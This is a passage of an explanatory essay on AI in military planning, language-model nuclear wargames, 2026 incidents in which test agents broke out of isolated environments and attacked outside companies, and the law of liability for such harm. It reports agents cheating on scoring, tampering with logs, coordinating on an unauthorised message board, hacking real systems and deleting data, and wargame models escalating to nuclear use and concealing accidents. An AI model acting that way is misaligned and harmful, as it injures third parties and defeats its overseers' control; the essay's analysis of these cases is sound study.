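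It is less clear how the error rates compared. A general on the project told reporters that the machines' plans weren't necessarily viable, but Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The two accounts could both be true if the staff also made many mistakes, as they did in the next experiment.

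The DASH-3 experiment in September 2025 set broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to write their plans, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the figure for the best software tool was 97%. Seven teams built tools for the experiment, but the article gives no validity figures for the other tools.

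The article doesn't define "viable" or say how many plans the evaluators examined. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and it seems to have checked whether each contained errors that would stop it from working. A plan can pass that check and still be a poor choice. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of whether the tools no longer made the kind of error reported from DASH-2.

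Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The team behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the experiments continued in 2026.

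The 97% result shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems, but not that the software found better ideas, because neither experiment reported how novel the plans were. Ten plans might be ten variations on a standard attack. In Ohlund's example, a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each needing different support, and any planner would recognise all of these options. Evaluators might also reject a sound plan because it contradicted their training, just as some players took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. To find out whether unusual plans are better, the Air Force would have to play them many times against an opponent free to respond.

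### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Tactical planners assume there is a fight. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models decide how far a conflict should go. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

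In every turn a model went through three steps. It first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. Then it forecast the opponent's next action. Finally it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They picked from 30 options, described in words. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, which the models did not see:

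| Value | Number of options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Surrender, withdrawal, a ceasefire proposal, symbolic restraint |
| 0 | 1 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a direct threat |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
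| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats of a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The paper reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16 (76%). Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which models did in 45 of about 650 choices.

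Other accounts use the 95% figure differently. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a King's College London press release, says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games.

The paper's own figure for tactical use may also include games in which nobody fired a weapon, because it counts every action valued at 450 or more, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. Some of the strikes may also have been ones that no model chose, because whenever a model picked a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne wanted to simulate accidents and miscommunication, but the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely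 to occur by accident* points out that the accidents always made things worse. They caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, in the fourth turn of one game.

### Restraint that ended at a deadline

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, play stopped after 12 to 20 turns and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

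| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its most severe action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was behind in the last turn of a 15-turn contest over minerals. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous, but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical strike and won. Unlike GPT-5.2, Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games, compared with six of six without one.

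The deadline may not explain all of this, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one scenario with a deadline, intelligence reports warned that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

When the models forecast each other's actions, Claude was within 50 points 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. A 50-point margin is easy to meet in the lower part of the scale. All 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model that always forecast 50 would count as right whenever its opponent chose a conventional option. Forecasts fell short of the opponent's action by 200 points or more in only 6% to 11% of cases, but some of these errors decided games.

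In one such game, GPT-5.2 had built a record of restraint over 18 turns. Citing this record, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. As in Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the record came from different circumstances, because by turn 19 time was running out.

### A broken taboo, or a game that rewarded escalation?

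No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint comes from fear of retaliation and how much from a moral norm, the nuclear taboo. Payne concludes that the taboo did not restrain his models, but judging that conclusion requires knowing what the game rewarded.

The side with the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Deaths did not affect who won. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had reached the level of tactical use. In one game between two copies of Claude, one copy was behind by 3.95 points but later won in the turn when it threatened a strategic strike (850) and the other made a lesser nuclear threat (350).

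The instructions also encouraged nuclear use. One scenario stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Another described the nuclear taboo as existing for good reason, but said that all options must be considered when the nation faces annihilation. A model that made concessions would have been playing badly by the standards it was given. The models found a way to win that most people would forbid in reality, but the game's scoring left out the reason for forbidding it, which is a familiar problem with objectives. The idea was not new, since Cold War strategists wrote at length about limited nuclear strikes.

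But incentives can't be the whole explanation. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 played under the same scoring rule but rarely used nuclear weapons, and it lost every game against another model. When it played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Oddly, no losing model tried a symbolic gesture of restraint, valued at −5, even though it would have given up barely more territory than returning to starting positions, which models chose 45 times.

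Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training data is to blame. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and says little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why three models presumably trained on much of the same literature behaved so differently.

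Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, without scoring or an opponent. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios. The models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

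The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A small rate per decision can add up to a large risk over a long crisis. That risk is still well below 95%, so Payne's rules, stories and opponents probably raised the rate.

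Framing also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would make the choice when it was presented as a move in an academic game. In this game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins without any risk of retaliation. The first nine rounds are fixed so that only the language of the prompt varies. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A firm prohibition should not depend on the language or on whether the decision is called a game.

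Leo Keay makes a different criticism in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence institute RUSI. He argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. He instead simulated specific scenarios hundreds of times, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. Their use usually stayed limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

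Keay is right that Payne's invented states and point scores are a poor basis for forecasting a real war, but Keay's own results do not independently confirm what people would do. He reports that they match conclusions from exercises with human players. However, he had given his model lessons from wargames and instructed it to weigh escalation against restraint, so some of the agreement may reflect those inputs.

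### People and models in the same wargame

No people played Payne's game, so we don't know how often they would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models but little about people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare the two, giving national-security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when details of the scenario changed. In another experiment from that period, described in a Stanford HAI policy brief, five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. These models are now several generations old, and without a newer comparison we can't tell whether the gap between models and experts has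 closed.

A wargame at George Mason University in November 2025 produced almost the opposite of Payne's result. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public.

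The model never threatened to use nuclear weapons. Experts on Russia complained that it was too logical and measured, escalating in small, regular steps, whereas Russia has historically alternated between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action. A likely reason, according to Wolfe, is that the instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

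Nuclear strikes occurred in Payne's game, which rewarded the more aggressive side, but not in this one, which penalised escalation. That fits the view that a model's objective largely determines how far it escalates. But the model here was also older and played only one five-turn game, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. The exercise also had no human team playing Russia. The experts judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible, but didn't test whether it would predict Russia's next move better than a person could.

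### When unpredictability deters and when it backfires

The experts wanted a less predictable opponent because real leaders sometimes gain from being hard to predict. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be a disaster for the side that made it. An opponent who is sure the threatener is sane may ignore the threat, but ignoring it becomes dangerous if the threatener might act irrationally or lose control. Richard Nixon's "madman theory" was an attempt to use this effect.

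Suppose that giving way would cost a country 10 and a nuclear war would cost it 1,000. Comparing expected costs, it should give way if

(risk of war if it refuses − risk of war if it gives way) × 1,000 > 10.

If refusing carries a 3% risk of war and giving way carries none, the left side is 30 and the threat works. If the threatener is so erratic that giving way still carries a 2.5% risk, the left side falls to 5. The country then has little reason to comply, and if it refuses, both sides face a 3% risk of war. A threat therefore works only if the threatened country is unsure what will happen if it refuses but confident that it will be safe if it complies. A country that expects an attack whatever it does may also decide to strike first.

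Even a successful bluff exposes both sides to a risk of war. If 20 separate crises each had a 3% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war would be 46%.

Gemini tried this strategy most openly in Payne's simulation. It mentioned unpredictability as an advantage in 29% of its turns, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its 12 games against other models, the worst record of the three. Claude, which did what it announced when little was at stake but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear, won eight. The sample is small, and the game encouraged such behaviour by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Still, threats seldom made opponents retreat. After nuclear-level actions of any kind, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time, though the rules gave them good reason not to.

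The simulated accidents show how this can endanger both sides. The program notified a model when its action had escalated by accident and prompted it to consider disclosing it. No model disclosed an accident to its opponent. Some treated appearing reckless as an advantage, while opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression and planned accordingly.

An AI adviser may be unpredictable without anyone having decided that it should be, unlike a leader who only pretends to be erratic and can stop. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test itself, which shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers vary. But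 a government that consulted such a model once would not know that it might have received different advice a minute later. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious either, as the most consistent one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### Checking plans that arrive in seconds

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned that models already advise the people who make decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. The protection this gives depends on whether those humans can judge the options a machine gives them.

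Checking every plan would be difficult because of the time it takes. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten plans from DASH-2, the check would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans of their own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, one person would need more than 100 hours to check the output of one tool.

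In practice, the software has to choose which plans a person sees, and this reintroduces the optimizer's curse. A tool that doesn't account for weather will give its highest scores to some plans that work only under clear skies. Plans with flaws the tool misses are therefore overrepresented among those the officer sees.

It can be more effective to correct the tool in advance than to catch its errors one at a time. Suppose that 30% of a tool's plans are flawed, as in the DASH-2 case where 70% were valid, and that reviewers never reject a sound plan:

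| Share of plans that are valid | Share of flawed plans the reviewer catches | Flawed plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 30% |
| 70% | 30% (hurried) | 23% |
| 70% | 80% (careful) | 8% |
| 90% | 30% (hurried) | 7% |

A hurried reviewer using the corrected tool does about as well as a careful reviewer using the original. The Air Force estimated that one change to the algorithm would have produced a correction of this size. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

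Reviewers also need relevant knowledge. In the George Mason game, a supervisor who checked the model's moves only for obvious errors let through one that cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone". The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention provides for no such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. In DASH-3, stressed staff working on unfamiliar problems got only 48% of their own plans right, so they may not be much better at judging a machine's plans under the same conditions.

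Other software can check fuel, range and timing as fast as the plans arrive. People could then concentrate on whether a plan serves the commander's purpose, what it puts at risk and how the enemy might interpret it. One DASH-3 participant called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. An officer who has to finish a plan will probably understand it better than one who only approves it, though finishing it takes up some of the time the tools save.

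The time allowed for review should depend on whether a mistake can be corrected. A commander can usually redirect a rerouted aircraft, but cannot take back a missile strike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow down so that tempers can cool. A reviewer may then help most by refusing to decide at the machine's pace, even if the plan contains no error.

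An officer who approves a plan every few seconds is formally accountable for every plan but has examined almost none of them. The people who chose the tool, decided how many plans it would display and set the time for review have more influence over the result than the officer, but their names won't be on the order. When AI agents act without waiting for approval, there may be no officer who signed the order.

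## AI agents in security tests: who answers for an action nobody planned

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents (language models equipped with tools) had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, though nobody had ordered or approved it. Developers test how well their agents can hack because criminals might use them for that. A human security tester agrees beforehand which systems are in bounds and knows that breaking into any others may be a crime. The agents went out of bounds to pursue their assigned tasks.

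### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board OpenAI had not authorised.

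Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, each in its own closed environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. As in Payne's nuclear game, the objective was a high score, and the scoring did not account for why some ways of getting one were forbidden.

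### Four cases at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases of its own on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth case, from January, which it had missed in its first search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives Anthropic's fuller analysis.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the tests. None of the instructions listed which systems were in bounds. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

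| Model | What it took its situation to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | A copy of the entire internet | Broke into strangers' accounts, but stopped on realising that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the test | Copied user data and deleted records at a company with a name like the fictional target's |
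| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task |

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. To test those statements, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record and changed the evidence it was shown. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown the same computer output without the earlier history.

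Anthropic therefore judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with what the company wanted from its models. It found biased reasoning, which favoured whatever justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task, but no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It had already reported milder forms of this bias and recklessness. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

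Like the edited plans in the GPT-4 pricing experiment, the restarts are better evidence than a model's own statements. They also suggest that the outcomes depended partly on luck, since the internal research model, which had originally stopped by itself, continued its attack in most of them. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission, so a clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that case. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the four cases independently.

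Anthropic believes none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Each break-in therefore resulted from an ordinary human mistake and an action no human had planned. A victim who sued would need to persuade a court that whoever made the mistake should answer for the action.

### How negligence works

In the United States, the usual claim would be negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, sets out the five things a plaintiff must prove. Foreseeability matters to three of them:

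| Element | Question for the court | Does foreseeability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant have to take care to avoid harming people like the plaintiff? | Yes, in most states |
| Breach | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would have? | Yes |
| Factual cause | Did the carelessness contribute to the harm? | No |
| Proximate cause | Is the harm closely enough connected to the carelessness? | Yes |
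| Injury | Did the plaintiff suffer harm that the law recognises? | No |

A judge decides whether there was a duty, while a jury usually decides on breach and proximate cause. To find a breach, jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and what precautions were available. A well-known version of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In modern terms, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

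cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose cutting a test off from the internet costs $50,000 and reduces the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%. If a break-in would do $10 million of damage, the precaution prevents an expected $90,000 of harm, so a developer who omits it is negligent. This calculation depends on knowing the probabilities, but the developer may have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of a novel action.

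The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both drivers were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, though the second will owe far more.

Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. Many courts ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. In one old case, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable. But defendants can sometimes escape liability by showing that an unexpected chain of events caused the harm.

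### Could a system's experience break the chain?

Scherer argued that designers intend their systems to surprise them, but worried that designers might escape liability for the same reason. A superseding cause is an unforeseeable event that happens after someone's carelessness and relieves them of liability. If a system learns from experience after leaving its designers, a court might treat that experience as a superseding cause. If the user had done nothing wrong either, the victim would have nobody to sue. Abungu describes similar concerns among other scholars, including Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee what even a system's builders cannot.

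This worry doesn't fit the incidents of 2026 well. Developers were still testing the agents, without the safeguards that protect released models, and any relevant experience came from the test itself rather than from years of use by customers. Courts also don't normally treat an event as a superseding cause if it is the danger that made the conduct careless. The main reason to isolate a hacking test is that the agent might attack something outside it. It therefore hardly matters if the agent does so in an unusual way, just as it hardly matters what route a dog took to bite a neighbour after its owner left the gate open.

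Scherer's worry is more serious when a customer has trained a system further, or when the harm has no obvious connection to the system's purpose. In these cases, the developer could plausibly say that the danger arose after the system left its control.

### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Whether an action was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would meet on a message board and attack a particular company to find out how a test was scored, but the risk that an agent trained to hack would attack a computer outside its test is obvious. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, two scholars whom Abungu discusses, favour the general description. They think it is enough that a reasonable developer could have foreseen this type of risk or harm.

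Abungu agrees and wants judges to apply the idea when they decide whether there was a duty. Some states require so much detail at this stage that a judge may dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly delays a heart operation and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error. Under Abungu's proposal, it would be enough that the agent malfunctioned or acted against human intentions and that someone was injured. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote a consequence.

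He argues that developers choose to build opaque systems that act independently because these perform better, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. This is a persuasive reason to make developers responsible, but he underestimates how much would be lost by using the alternatives. The more transparent options he lists include decision trees and simple rules, which may work for credit scoring but could not do the work of a general-purpose agent, so for many tasks the choice is whether to build the agent at all.

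A broader objection is that almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. "AI may do something harmful" covers everything, but gives a developer no idea which precaution to take. Abungu answers that juries would still consider the details, so a careful developer could win. But the victim would still have to prove carelessness, and the developer holds most of the evidence. His proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

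### A reason for developers not to look

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane focuses more on what developers choose to find out. Ordinary people cannot reliably predict how an AI system will behave, because they expect something that talks like a person to act like one. The system's developer could discover many of the dangers through testing, but has little incentive to test and even less to publish the results. Courts consider what a defendant should have known, but that is hard to establish if nobody has investigated.

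Rane proposes that courts instead start by presuming that AI systems are less predictable than people and that nobody should use them where they could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough studies of its system's behaviour, letting independent experts test it under realistic conditions, and giving them the data and code needed to check the results. Regulators might also offer some protection from liability to companies that were unusually open about dangers.

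This would reward testing, but it could also reward long reports that miss the important danger. Rane overstates the case in writing that the leading companies publish no such tests. Anthropic had described milder versions of Mythos 5's faults in documents accompanying earlier models. Publishing those descriptions did not prevent the break-ins, and tests before Mythos 5's release did not show how severe the faults were. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds.

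Without the kind of protection Rane suggests, openness may even increase a developer's legal risk, because a published warning is evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

### Strict liability, certification and compensation funds

Strict liability avoids much of the argument about foreseeability by making a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In the example above, isolating the test still leaves a 0.1% chance of a break-in, with an expected cost of $10,000 per test. Victims bear that loss under negligence if the developer was careful, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay. This gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that a court would never think to require. Supporters also argue that those who profit from AI should pay for its accidents. Rane adds that manufacturers know far more than consumers about defects, which is one justification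 for strict product liability.

American plaintiffs are already claiming strict liability. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging both strict liability and negligence (PPC Land, 2026). The usual objection is that strict liability discourages useful inventions, because the developer pays for accidents but receives only part of the benefit to society. Strict liability is also of limited use if the damage exceeds the company's assets, and the victim must still prove that the system caused the harm.

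Scherer preferred to combine liability with certification by a government agency that would examine AI systems for safety. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while companies that sold uncertified systems would be strictly liable. This gives developers a reason to seek certification without banning uncertified systems. But the agency, like Anthropic's own testers, would have difficulty inferring from tests how a system would act in reality. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation, two newer models took seriously harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the company is unsure how they would act in reality. Certification also requires testing uncertified systems, and these break-ins happened during tests.

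A compensation fund would pay victims without having to establish who was at fault. In the United States, a small tax on vaccines finances a fund for people injured by them. A similar levy on AI developers could help when the company responsible is bankrupt or nobody can identify it. However, the vaccine fund relies partly on a list of known injuries, and nobody can list novel harms in advance. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so it would do little to prevent accidents unless the fund could recover its costs from those at fault.

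### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from the test environment. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

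California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The state calls OpenAI's models unpredictable but the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both claims can be true if foreseeability requires predicting only the kind of harm. A developer that knows its agents act unpredictably and can hack has a good reason to keep them isolated, even if it can't predict their next target.

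Some of the evidence does little to show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents had been able to disable monitoring, and research it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came after the attack, so they mainly support his claim that the danger continues. The figure of 80 losses of control helps show that the attack was foreseeable only if OpenAI knew of some of them beforehand. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack would be much stronger evidence, if the state can prove them.

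OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. His comparison with other laboratories could help OpenAI if it shows that the company took as much care as they did, although American courts can find a practice careless even when the whole industry follows it. The comparison could also hurt OpenAI, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable if every major laboratory knows about it.

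California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence. Those laws have their own tests, so a ruling might not settle how foreseeability works in negligence. The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged conduct. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

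Four advocacy groups have brought a broader case under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. If courts order changes only at OpenAI, its competitors could keep running equally risky tests.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

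EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products that reach the market after that date. Under the 1985 directive, it was disputed whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly includes software and AI systems, whether downloaded or used online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

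Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court judging this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to rejecting Scherer's superseding-cause argument outright. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by updates under their control.

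The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. Unlike the rules on credit scoring, these rules help people who cannot get a usable explanation of what the system did.

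Foreseeability still has some role. Unless a country chooses otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is harder than proving reasonable care, because it depends on what anyone could have known. A developer could not escape liability just because it never looked for the defect.

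The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A model that a company is still testing internally has generally not reached the market either. The directive also excludes purely financial loss and discrimination, so a borrower refused a loan because of a faulty credit score could not claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make AI negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mainly on national law, and would usually need to prove that the developer was at fault.

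## Designs that limit how far a system may depart from human practice

A court can make a developer pay for a harmful action only after it has happened. Engineers can make some of these actions less likely by limiting how far a system may depart from what people already do. These limits also exclude some good novel options, so designers have to decide how much improvement to give up for safety.

### Cooling Google's data centres

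In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and the operators decided whether to use them. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling work across more cooling machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so they asked for a system that could act by itself.

The system described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain, which helps against the optimizer's curse. From the remaining actions that satisfy the operators' safety limits, it picks the one that should use the least energy.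 A local control system then checks that choice against its own limits before applying it.

If the system breaks a limit anyway, the equipment switches smoothly to a neutral state. Staff can also take over at any time, and the data centre then goes back to conventional rules of thumb.

When the system first took control, cooling needed 12% less energy than it had historically. Nine months later, with much more data to learn from, the saving was about 30%. The system also surprised the operators. For example, it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

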